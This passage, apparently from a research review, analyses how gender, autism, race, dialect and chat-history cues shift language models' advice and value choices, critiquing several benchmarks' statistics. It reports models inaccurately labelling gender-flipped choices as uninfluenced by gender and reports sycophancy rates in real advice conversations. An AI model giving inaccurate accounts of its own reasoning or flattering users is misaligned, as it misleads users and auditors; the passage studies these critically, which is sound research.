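Liu and colleagues report the tilt in two ways. The first, called $g$ here, is the share of flips that favour the woman's proposal. The second, $P(F)$, is the share of all choices between a man's and a woman's proposal that went to the woman's. They say $P(F)$ tilts the same way but less strongly, which makes it look like additional support.

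In fact, $P(F)$ follows from $g$ and the flip rate $d$. If a choice does not flip when the roles swap gender, the model has supported the same proposal twice, once when it was the man's and once when it was the woman's. These cases always split evenly. If the choice does flip, the woman's proposal wins both times in a share $g$ of cases. Together,

$$P(F)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-d)+d\,g=0.5+d\,(g-0.5).$$

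For GPT-4o mini, $0.5+0.0736\times0.3491=0.5257$, which is exactly the published figure. The formula also reproduces the figures for the other six models to within rounding.

The tilt across all choices has to be weaker than the tilt among choices that flip, because most choices do not flip, and the ones that don't are always split evenly. Liu and colleagues infer from the weaker overall tilt that gender effects are most visible where the model's decision is unstable, but the benchmark therefore has only one finding about direction.

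$P(F)$ is still useful for measuring the size of the cue effect. GPT-4o mini supported a proposal 52.6% of the time when a woman made it and 47.4% when a man did, so the cue effect is about 5 percentage points. The 60% and 82% calculated from Levy and colleagues' scores correspond to cue effects of about 19 and 63 points. The two studies used different models, languages and scenarios, so the smaller effect in GPT-4o mini does not show that the tilt has shrunk over time.

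### Close calls and stable rankings

Gender cues changed 6.64% of choices between values that are close together on Schwartz's circle, compared with 5.92% between distant ones. They changed 6.79% of choices in the extreme versions of the dilemmas and 5.95% in the normal versions. The domain made little difference, with 6.33% changed in the workplace and 6.21% in the family.

Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to near-ties. If a model clearly favors one proposal, a gender label will not change its choice, but if the two are almost tied, the label can. Results from Llama 3.1 8B support this, since its choices changed most for pairs of values that it otherwise ranked close together. The explanation is less convincing for severity. Liu and colleagues suggest that high stakes may make a decision harder, but high stakes could also make one proposal clearly better. All these differences are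 below one percentage point.

The overall ranking of the ten values hardly changed between versions. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the least stable ranking, only neighbouring values changed places. Benevolence and universalism ranked highest in every version, and power and hedonism ranked lowest. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, similarly found that models tend to favour universalism and benevolence and to oppose power.

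The stable rankings are weak evidence against a gender effect, even a large one. The benchmark includes every pair of values in both orders, so the woman proposes each value as often as the man does. A model that simply favoured women's proposals would give every value the same advantage and leave the ranking unchanged, so an audit that checked only the ranking could miss the effect.

### Gender compared with age and country

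*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. For example, a guest at a dinner in India can either start eating while the food is hot or wait for the host to begin. The researchers varied the country, age and gender of both the person acting and the person affected. Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%.

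They also ran a demographic ablation, giving the models the same kind of situation with no age or gender, only one of the two, or both. The figures show how often each model allowed the personal preference.

| Model | Neither | Age only | Gender only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 76.3% | 77.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.6% | 36.6% | 37.1% | 36.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21.1% | 23.9% | 23.2% | 24.6% |
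| Qwen3 4B | 19.3% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Adding gender alone changed how often each model followed the norm by no more than about 2 points. Adding both attributes made Llama follow the norm more often and OLMo less often, so an average across models would hide part of the effect. DeepSeek and Mistral almost always followed the norm, so their rates had little room to rise.

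The ablation tests only whether mentioning gender matters. In a separate comparison of women and men, the models allowed the preference in 15.4% of cases between two women and 14.2% of cases between two men. The difference was larger for Llama, at 36.1% against 32.5%. In the ablation, Llama allowed the preference about three quarters of the time, so rates are comparable only within each analysis. This mismatch also suggests that something in the setup other than demographics affected Llama's answers far more than gender did.

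The 0.7% effect may be consistent with the tilt of 4 to 9 points that Liu and colleagues found, because the two studies average over different things. Borah and colleagues use one arrangement in which the person acting wants to follow the preference and the other person favours the norm, and another in which these wishes are reversed. A model that always sided with the woman would allow a female actor's preference more often in the first arrangement and less often in the second. If the reported average pools these arrangements, as it appears to, most of the tilt would cancel out.

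### Advice after a user discloses autism

In both of these benchmarks, the attribute belongs to people in a story. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) instead studies users' requests for advice about their own lives, with and without a sentence saying that the user is autistic. A typical question is whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day or politely decline. Most audits of advice don't vary autism, but the study shows how large a cue's effect can be in everyday dilemmas.

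The researchers took 12 documented stereotypes about autistic people and had six models write 120 scenarios for each. Before testing autism, they checked that the scenarios measured the right thing by adding the stereotyped trait or its opposite, such as "I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills". This changed the advice significantly in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype, while disclosing autism did so in 36.

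Disclosing autism changed advice about social invitations the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 15.5% of the time without the disclosure and 74.4% with it. Across the six models, the disclosure made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely on average. Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices. The disclosure had almost no effect in the scenarios about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

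Wohn and colleagues report a gap of 0.79 for Claude and invitations. They divide the difference between the two rates by the larger one, so the lower rate was 79% below the higher. The difference was 59 percentage points, not 79. On the same scale, a change from 5% to 10% would be a gap of 0.5.

The comparison prompt only left out the disclosure, whereas a placebo prompt would have replaced it with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Part of the change might therefore come from the user disclosing something personal, whatever it is. This is unlikely to explain most of the change, since the same sentence had large effects on some topics and almost none on others.

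Stereotypes explain only some of the pattern. If a model treated autistic users as introverts, autism should change its advice most in the same scenarios where introversion does. For invitations, the correlation between the two effects was 0.55 in Claude 3.5 Haiku but only 0.10 in Qwen3 235B. Averaged over all 12 stereotypes, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 across the models. Wohn and colleagues suggest that a general tendency towards caution also contributes.

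It is harder to say whether the change is harmful here than in the gender benchmark, where the researchers designed the dilemmas so that gender should not matter. People who mention their autism usually want the answer to take it into account. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults. Some welcomed advice that protected them from burnout, but others found it infantilizing, and one objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

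### Explanations that leave gender out

Liu and colleagues asked every model to label the influence of gender on its choice as direct, indirect, absent or impossible to determine. For choices that flipped when the roles swapped gender, they counted how often the model had labelled at least one of its two answers "No Influence". GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max did this for every flip. The accompanying reasons were usually based on the logic of the scenario, the merits of the proposal or general principles.

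The Llama models look far more candid, with rates of 5% and 7%, but they described about nine in ten of their answers as indirectly influenced by gender. If they describe choices that do not flip the same way, the label does not help identify which choices gender affected, and the low rates are not evidence of insight.

Liu and colleagues call their measure the Bias Denial Rate, but a wrong "No Influence" label need not be concealment. A model that answers one prompt cannot see its answer to the other version, so it cannot check whether its choice would have flipped. Some flips are also noise, and for these "No Influence" may be correct. The measure does show that these labels are a poor substitute for a paired test, because an auditor who relied on GPT-4o mini's labels would have missed all 530 flips.

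Asking about gender may hide part of the effect. When Liu and colleagues removed that question for Qwen3-Max, the only model they tested this way, its average flip rate rose from 3.37% to 4.22%, and its flip rate for role swaps from 5.60% to 7.38%.

Other studies found similar gaps between what models say and what they choose. Borah and colleagues report that models often added reasons about respect and deference when a person's age changed, but rarely gave an explicitly gendered reason when a change of gender altered their choice. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that models declared in a questionnaire with their choices in scenarios and found only a weak match, as it did for the human participants.

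Explanations can also make users less suspicious. When Wohn and colleagues showed participants charts of how the advice changed after disclosure, many assumed the reasoning behind it was biased or condescending. Some judged it more kindly after reading a model's explanation based on comfort and energy levels, although the change in the advice was the same. One participant recommended asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers.

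## Career questions compared with personal questions

Someone who has a job offer in another city, and whose partner would stay behind, can ask a model about it as a career decision or as a relationship decision. The facts are the same, but the model may give the job more weight in one version than in the other. The user's gender may also affect the advice more in one version, and either effect could occur without the other.

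Measuring both takes four prompts, one for each combination of two framings and two genders. This table uses invented figures for how often a model might advise the user to take the job.

| Framing | Man | Woman | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Personal | 55% | 43% | 12 points |

In this example the framing matters for everyone. Averaged over men and women, the model recommends the job 68% of the time under career framing and 49% of the time under personal framing. The gender gap also grows from 4 points to 12. Statisticians call the difference between the two gaps the interaction:

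$$(55-43)-(70-66)=8\text{ points}.$$

Switching to personal framing lowers the rate by 15 points for men and by 23 points for women. If the gender gap were 4 points in both rows, the interaction would be zero, and the framing would change the advice by the same amount for men and women.

Most published studies compare different dilemmas about work and private life rather than the same dilemma framed in two ways, so the effect of framing is hard to isolate.

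### Values in four advice forums

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, looked at which values models favour in real dilemmas. They used 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums: 1,760 from a career forum, 484 from a friendship forum, 389 from a men's forum and 3,095 from a women's forum. Each post came with two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. In one post, the user could move to a city ("fulfillment") or stay in a small town ("stability"). The researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

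Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose one option in every dilemma. For each pair of values $i$ and $j$, Chen and colleagues calculated how often the model preferred $i$ when the two were in conflict:

$$R_{ij}=\frac{\text{times the model prefers } i}{\text{dilemmas that set } i \text{ against } j}.$$

The overall winning rate of a value is the average of its three pairwise rates:

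$$R_i=\tfrac{1}{3}(R_{ij}+R_{ik}+R_{il}).$$

If growth won 70% of the time against connection, 60% against security and 50% against achievement, its winning rate would be 60%, the average of the three. Each rate counts equally, so a value's winning rate doesn't rise just because it was compared more often with a value that usually loses.

Growth had a higher winning rate than connection in all three models, by 12.5 points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for DeepSeek and 19.9 for Gemini. It also led in every forum, although DeepSeek's difference in the men's forum was not statistically significant. The lead was larger in the friendship forum (32 to 35 points) than in the career forum (18 to 24 points), so the models' preference for growth was not limited to career questions.

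In all three models, security won 6 to 9 points more often in the women's forum than in the career forum, and growth won 8 to 10 points less often. These forums differ in topic as well as gender, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models steer women towards safety. Chen and colleagues also compared the women's forum with the men's and found no significant difference for any value in any model. GPT-4o's winning rate for security was almost identical in the two. The men's forum is small enough that the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but these results give no clear evidence of an effect of gender.

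The results also do not fit a simple rule that personal questions make models more cautious. The friendship forum is as personal as the women's forum, but its winning rates for security and growth did not differ significantly from those in the career forum.

The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues did not vary the framing. The models saw each post and its two options without the name of the forum. The forums also contain different problems. The most common conflict was between stability and growth in the career forum, and between security and respect in the women's forum. "Security" might mean keeping a steady job in one post and leaving a frightening partner in another. The writers differ too, and Chen and colleagues did not try to identify them, so a post in the women's forum may not have been written by a woman. A model unaffected by framing or gender could produce all of these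 differences by picking the more sensible option in each dilemma.

### Marriage and managers

A cross-cultural audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), found a sharper contrast between work and private life. Jeripity Venkata gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in versions for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The gap is the score minus a figure for the user's country from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, so a positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the survey answers.

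The largest of the ten gaps, +1.85, was for a dilemma in which a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to leave her job. The only clearly negative gap, −0.26, was for one in which the user is certain that a manager's decision will cause harm, but colleagues advise staying quiet. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models' advice is highly individualist about personal life but deferential to authority at work.

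Much of this contrast comes from the survey figures, which differ between the two dilemmas. Adding them back to the gaps gives average advice scores of about 4.26 for the woman's career and 3.11 for the manager. These scores differ by 1.15 points, while the gaps differ by 2.11. The advice about the manager was close to the neutral score of 3, so it was deferential only relative to the survey.

The survey figures may not measure the intended attitudes. The paper uses question 71 for attitudes to authority and question 75 for views on gender roles, but in the survey's questionnaire for that wave, those numbers appear to belong to questions about confidence in the government and in universities.

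A difference of 1.15 points is still substantial on a five-point scale, but the prompts differ in more than their setting. The woman says that she does not want to give up her career. The other user says that objecting openly "can seriously damage my career and relationships". A model may advise caution because of that warning, even if it does not generally do so for workplace questions. The woman's dilemma is also hard to classify as a career or personal question, since it is about a job as much as a marriage.

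The audit has no version in which a wife expects her husband to leave his job, so it can't show whether the user's gender affected the advice. Jeripity Venkata describes the comparisons between topics as suggestive because there are only ten prompts.

### Does gender matter more in private life?

The negotiation experiments by Born and colleagues can fill only the career row of the table above, since all their users asked about jobs. The value benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers both settings, and its average flip rates were almost equal for workplace and family scenarios. The difference was slightly larger for Llama 3.1 8B, whose flip rate was 8.74% in workplace scenarios and 9.66% in family scenarios.

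These rates measure how sensitive a model's choices are to gender, not which values it favors. A model could put achievement first on career questions and benevolence first on personal questions and still have the same flip rate on both.

A model could also flip equally often on work and family questions but in opposite directions, favouring men's proposals at work and women's at home. The benchmark's overall results nearly rule this out for some models. When a man and a woman swapped roles, 98.5% of Qwen3-14B's flips favoured the woman's proposal. If a quarter of those flips came from the workplace, one of four domains, at least 94% of the workplace flips favoured the woman too. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overall share was 69%, so the direction could still differ between work and family.

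Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, found more variation between topics. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 11,270 real conflicts from Reddit with every combination of genders for the narrator and the other party. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault. All four blamed the narrator more often when the other party was a woman, by a net 2.6 to 9.4 percentage points.

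This effect was 1.3 to 3.3 points stronger in conflicts about relationships and 1.9 to 5.3 points weaker in conflicts about family, after adjustment for the other themes in each post. In conflicts about work, it did not differ significantly from the rest. "Private life" may therefore be too broad a category, because it would average the stronger effect for relationships with the weaker one for family.

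The narrator's own gender is closer to a cue about the user. Its effect was smaller and did not vary significantly between conflicts about work, family and relationships. These results are verdicts about blame rather than advice, and the comparison between themes still uses different conflicts for each theme.

### Work and family in the same story

*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests conflicts between career and personal demands. In its stories, the narrator has two roles that make demands at the same time. In one, a researcher with a paper deadline gets a call about a child's high fever. Shin, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which role the user should prioritize, either with no description of the user or with an opening such as "As a man".

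From the model's choices, they calculated a strength for each role, averaged the strengths within five domains of life and scaled the averages to add up to 100. The results are relative strengths, not the share of answers that favoured each domain. The last column below gives a rough conversion. In their statistical model, a role with strength $a$ beats one with strength $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$.

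| Description of the user | Family score | Occupation score | Rough chance that a family role beats a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.3 | 70.3 | 19% |
| Man | 26.7 | 56.7 | 32% |
| Woman | 18.6 | 64.0 | 23% |

GPT-4.1 gave family more priority when the user was a man, the opposite of the traditional stereotype and of the pattern in the negotiation advice. Part of the rise from the first row may have nothing to do with gender, because Shin and colleagues also tried four racial labels, and all six labels raised the family score above the score without a label. Comparing men with women avoids this problem because both prompts contain a label.

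The jobs GPT-4.1 ranked highest include air traffic controller, ambulance driver and lifeguard, where neglecting the role could kill people, so the high scores for occupation do not mean that it puts ambition before family. In its explanations, it justified family roles almost entirely by benevolence, while the most common value for occupations was security, at 49%. A promotion or a move for a better job would raise different considerations.

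Shin and colleagues therefore come closest to testing whether gender changes the balance between work and family. They do not test framing, because every story includes both work and family and the question is always the same.

### Keeping the dilemma the same

The four-prompt design is evidence about framing only if the job, salary, distance, partner's situation and two options stay the same in every prompt. One sentence can then set the framing, such as "I need advice about my career" or "I need advice about my relationship". It should be in the same place and of similar length in each prompt, and researchers should try several wordings in case one has an effect of its own.

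Matching career and personal questions by value conflict alone is not enough. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, which measured people's values rather than models', used three real posts about career, family and household decisions. All three set a personal interest against a social one and were about equally hard to read. This is better than comparing whole forums, but the posts still describe different situations. The family post was about an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship who wanted to become a personal trainer, which could also count as a career question.

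The career and personal versions of a dilemma also have to make the same request, because one added sentence can change the answers. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an informal test. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use time and money to do the most good. When the author asked models which jobs are morally best, they typically avoided a concrete answer. The author then added "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment" and asked ten configurations of leading models. By the author's count, seven named work on catastrophic risks from AI as the best or second-best job. If only the career version of a dilemma asked for a firm choice, the effect of that request would look like an effect of career framing.

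Five days after the test, the author added a note that the results were "more prompt-sensitive than I'd thought". This applied mainly to a companion question about giving money away, where changing "where would you give it" to "what would you do with it" made some difference. Rewording the career questions produced similar answers. One commenter tried a much more personal prompt, in which a parent whose son had just been to hospital asked how to help others, and found no mention of effective altruism in Gemini's replies. But that prompt changed the story and the request as well as the tone.

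What the user seems to want can be another confound. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations, of which 26% were about careers and 12% about relationships. An automatic grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of all conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Claude may handle relationships differently, but users also pushed back against its answers more often in those conversations (21%, compared with an average of 15% in other domains).

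Pushback alone explains little of the difference. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, so 6 more cases of pushback per 100 conversations would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point. Anthropic also points to Claude hearing only the user's side of a dispute. In the job dilemma, a personal version with a few extra complaints about the partner might get more advice to leave, whatever the framing.

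The partner's gender is easy to overlook. If the prompt says only "my partner", a model may assume that a male user has a girlfriend and a female user has a boyfriend. Any difference in the advice could then be a response to the partner's assumed gender. Sharma and colleagues give an example close to this dilemma, in which a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend, but none did when the partner was a boyfriend. Researchers can separate the two influences by stating the partner's gender and testing every combination, which doubles the number of prompts from four to eight.

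A user who calls the decision a relationship question has told the model something about what worries them, so good advice may change with the framing even when everything else is fixed. A framing effect that differs by gender is harder to defend, because a man and a woman who use the same sentence have given the same information about their priorities.

The size of an interaction can also depend on how researchers measure it. In the invented table, the man's odds of being advised to take the job are 1.2 times the woman's under career framing and 1.6 times under personal framing, so gender matters more in the personal version whether measured in percentage points or odds. If the career rates were instead 98% for the man and 94% for the woman, the gap would still be 4 points, but the man's odds would be about 3 times the woman's. Gender would then matter more in the career version when measured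 in odds, even though the gap in points would still be larger in the personal version.

Estimating an interaction also takes a lot of data, because the estimate combines the random variation of four rates. With 100 independent replies per prompt, the 8-point interaction would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. With 1,000 per prompt, it would fall to about 3 points, but the result would still apply to only one dilemma. Supporting a claim about career and personal questions in general would require testing the same four versions of many dilemmas.

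## Names, labels, dialect and chat history as signals of identity

To compare the advice that men and women receive, researchers must choose how to indicate the user's gender to the model. Born and colleagues used first names in their main experiment, while Liu and colleagues used explicit gender labels. If models respond to gender or race as such, this choice should make little difference. Tonneau and colleagues tested that assumption by asking three models the same questions about health, salaries and law with four kinds of cue, using 14.8 million prompts in total.

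### One question under four cues

The table shows one of the health questions. Every version goes on to ask whether the user should go to the doctor and allows only a yes or no answer.

| Cue | How the prompt begins |
| --- | --- |
| None | "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days." |
| First name | A memory line, "User name is Tyrone", then the same sentence |
| Label | A memory line, "User is a Black male", then the same sentence |
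| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." |
| Chat history | A Black man's earlier chat about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, then the same sentence |

From each of three published lists of names, the researchers took the 50 most strongly associated with each of four groups: Black men, Black women, White men and White women. For the dialect cue, GPT-5 nano translated the prompts into African American English. A native speaker checked all 546 text components of the prompts and corrected two. Dialect signals only race, and its comparison prompt is the original in standard English. The chat histories were real conversations with American participants in two research datasets, PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset.

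The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and the much larger GPT-5.2.

### Same group, different shifts

Tonneau and colleagues first measured how far each cue moved the answer to each question. For cue $A$ and question $s$, the shift is

$$d(A,s)=Y(A,s)-Y(\text{no cue},s).$$

They then correlated the shifts across questions. If a typically Black name and the label "Black" were interchangeable, both would shift the answer to each question in the same direction, and the correlation would be close to 1.

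| Comparison (race) | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, chat histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, name and label | 0.84 |
| Same group, chat history and another type of cue | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and another type of cue | 0.49 |

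The shifts therefore depended much more on the type of cue than on the group it signalled. Labels separated the groups most, but even with labels, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.89.

Black and White users could have received different advice despite the correlation of 0.98. A correlation is unaffected by constant differences, so it would still be 1 if every Black user got a salary figure $5,000 below that of a White user with the same job. The correlation also reflects the effect of the memory line itself. If adding the line makes a model more cautious on some questions, the shifts will look alike whatever name it contains. A placebo line with no information about the user would have separated this effect from the effect of the name.

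### Gaps that change direction

Constant differences do show up in a second analysis. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue, in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In 8 of the 9 combinations, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same happened in 8 of 9 when they compared women with men.

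They also calculated that an audit with a single cue would give a different result from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6% for gender (14 of 62). For race, dialect differed from the majority in 6 of the 9 combinations and chat history in 5, while names rarely did.

The paper describes these as audits that would get the direction of the gap wrong. This is a slight overstatement because the researchers allowed three verdicts (favours one group, favours the other, no difference), and some disagreements are between a small gap and none. The majority verdict isn't necessarily correct either. Three of the seven or eight cues in most combinations were lists of names with nearly identical results, so names had three votes and dialect had one. Replacing the majority with a weighted average of the cues left the percentages unchanged, but the average still included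 all three lists.

Most of the gaps are also small. GPT-5.2's salary ratios for race ranged from 0.999 to 1.018. If a White user were told to request $100,000, a Black user would be told to request between $99,900 and $101,800, depending on the cue. With up to a million prompts per cue, even differences this small can be statistically significant. The reversals are good evidence that small gaps have no stable direction, but they don't show heavy discrimination against a group under one cue and heavy favouritism towards it under another.

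### How strongly a cue suggests a group

The disagreement may arise because some cues give the model little information about the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts again and told them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
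| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Chat history | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

When the prompt had no cue, Llama and OLMo-2 guessed that nearly every user was White, and most names did not change that guess. But in *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that models recovered the intended race almost perfectly from a first name and surname together. The prompts in the advice study had only a first name, placed above an unrelated question, which may explain much of the difference.

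### What else a cue carries

The other explanation is that each cue changes more than the user's apparent group. In the test by Morla and colleagues, the social status that models attributed to a person varied with the race the name suggested. They conclude that differences in responses between names reflect everything a name conveys, including class and familiarity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cautions that a model that links a surname to an elite university will not necessarily favour that surname in a later decision.

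Names may also have little effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, which used applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. None of the replication's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Dialect and chat histories change the text itself much more than names and labels do. Tonneau and colleagues measured the reading level of the prompts with the Flesch-Kincaid score, which uses the length of sentences and words to estimate the American school grade needed to read a text. Prompts without a cue scored about 6. Dialect lowered the score by 0.7, while names raised it by 1.1 to 1.3, labels by 1.6 and chat histories by 4.5 to 5.1. Chat histories also made the prompts four to seven times as long and far more positive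 in tone.

### The cue, the guess and the reading level

To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a regression for each model and task:

$$Y=\alpha_s+\beta_1\,\text{guess}+\beta_2\,\text{cue}+\beta_3\,\text{grade}+\varepsilon.$$

The term $\alpha_s$ gives each question its own starting level, so the regression compares only versions of the same question. The next two coefficients measure how the advice differs when the model guesses that the user is Black rather than White ($\beta_1$) and when the cue is meant to signal a Black rather than a White user ($\beta_2$). The last, $\beta_3$, is the difference for each additional grade of reading difficulty. These are the results for salary advice:

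| Model | Guess: Black rather than White | Cue: Black rather than White | One grade harder to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2 | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

In all three models, the advice differed more by the group the model guessed than by the intended group, and both differences slightly favoured Black users. Reading level could matter just as much. A chat history that raises the prompt's reading level by five grades would be associated with a figure about $2,000 higher from OLMo-2 and about $1,300 lower from GPT-5.2.

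These coefficients are weak evidence about causes. The regression has no term for the type of cue, so the effect of reading level may reflect any other difference between chat histories and names. OLMo-2 guessed Black almost only when a label said so, so the coefficient for its guesses mostly measures its response to labels. The guess was a significant predictor in 7 of the 9 combinations in these regressions, but in only 3 when the researchers re-estimated them for a robustness check. Adding controls for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness brought the number to 4. Guess, cue and reading level together explained less than 5% of the variation in Llama's answers to the same question.

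### Dialect without a guess about race

OLMo-2 is better evidence that a cue can change advice without revealing the user's group, because it never guessed that a writer of African American English was Black. Compared with standard English, the dialect made the model about 8% more likely to recommend a doctor and 4% more likely to answer yes to a legal question, and lowered its salary figures by 8%.

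Any rewording of a question can change a model's answer, but random effects should mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, so they are unlikely to explain an 8% drop in average salary. However, OLMo-2 may have responded to informal language in general. Testing this would require prompts in another informal variety of English. Tonneau and colleagues avoided a matched White dialect because it would have introduced differences of region or class.

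Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, separated the effects of writing style and rewording more fully, but studied decisions about consumer complaints, not advice. Two models independently rewrote every complaint in 36 styles suggesting different ages, places, education levels and social classes, so Priest could check whether the supposed writer made a consistent difference across both versions. In the one decision system that gave probabilities, consistent differences between writers accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model had done the rewriting, the individual paraphrase, the order of the options and random variation.

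Groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often their complaints earned money, and these gaps were related mainly to vocabulary, grammar and politeness. Wording mattered more for individuals, since two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases.

### Earlier conversations

Chat history is the most common of these cues in ordinary use, because every question after the first in a chat comes with earlier messages. Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 PRISM conversations from 1,396 people, added identical questions to the end of each, and compared the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B by group. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. However, the largest average salary gap was just over $400.

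Both results can be true because thousands of conversations are enough to detect a tiny change in the probability that a model answers yes. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences have the most effect. They did not analyse what in the conversations caused the differences, and some participants may have stated their identity outright.

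Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, looked for the cause. They repeated most of the experiment with three newer or smaller models and added the Community Alignment Dataset. Where salary figures differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, while the figures for individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The conversations also gave the models little information about users' identities. Gender and English proficiency were the only traits that even Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, could classify better than by always guessing the largest group.

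The researchers then tried to predict the advice from users' demographics, conversation topic, and stylistic features such as emotion, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor. In the Community Alignment Dataset, all these predictors together explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary figures. Llama tended to give higher figures when the conversation was about luxury travel and lower figures when it was about tight budgets or job searches.

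They also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic differed by almost $1,500. Belonging to different groups added at most $14 to that difference, and discussing different topics added about $180. PRISM's topic categories are broad, so part of the $1,500 may come from what each person said within the topic.

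The topics users discuss vary with their demographics. Younger users discussed job searches more often, and Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that this helps explain their slightly lower salary figures. A model could thus treat groups differently on average without inferring anything about them. But including topic in the regressions reduced the small influence of demographic features by only about 14% on average, so most of that influence must have another source.

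### When users state who they are

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested names, stated attributes and chat histories on seven models. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered yes to a health question when the prompt had no cue. When users stated their gender, it answered no to women, men and non-binary people. When the cue was a first name, it answered yes to the man and no to both the woman and the person with a unisex name. When the cue was a chat history, it answered yes to everyone. Of these three cues, only names would have led an audit to report a gender gap on this question.

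Weeber and colleagues found that answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. They correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts that the cues caused. A surgeon gets a higher salary figure than a cashier under any cue, so the answers correlate strongly even if each cue shifts them differently. These correlations therefore do not necessarily contradict the 0.66 found by Tonneau and colleagues.

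The conclusions about groups depended heavily on the cue. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, the groups differed significantly in 20 when users stated the attribute in their own message, in 9 after a real chat history, and in only 1 when the system prompt contained a name. Another cue produced the same differences in only 2 of the 9 cases with chat histories. The researchers suggest that models treat a stated attribute as a request for tailored advice. The number of responses makes the result for chat histories look more secure than it is, because only five conversations represented each group and the researchers did not control their topics.

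The direction of a gap can differ between studies, as it does for age. In this study, older users got salary figures up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. Using chat histories, Kearney and colleagues found lower figures for older users, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower figures for younger users with some of the same conversations. Changing the models can therefore reverse a small gap even when the type of cue stays the same.

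Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar contrast between stating an identity and signalling it. They asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 12B failed to give a usable completion 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a White man. When dialect was the only signal, the gap was 0.6 points. Completing sentences is very different from giving advice, and the study used only one invented instruction to represent each dialect, so the contrast might not hold for the way people actually write.

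### Clean labels or realistic signals

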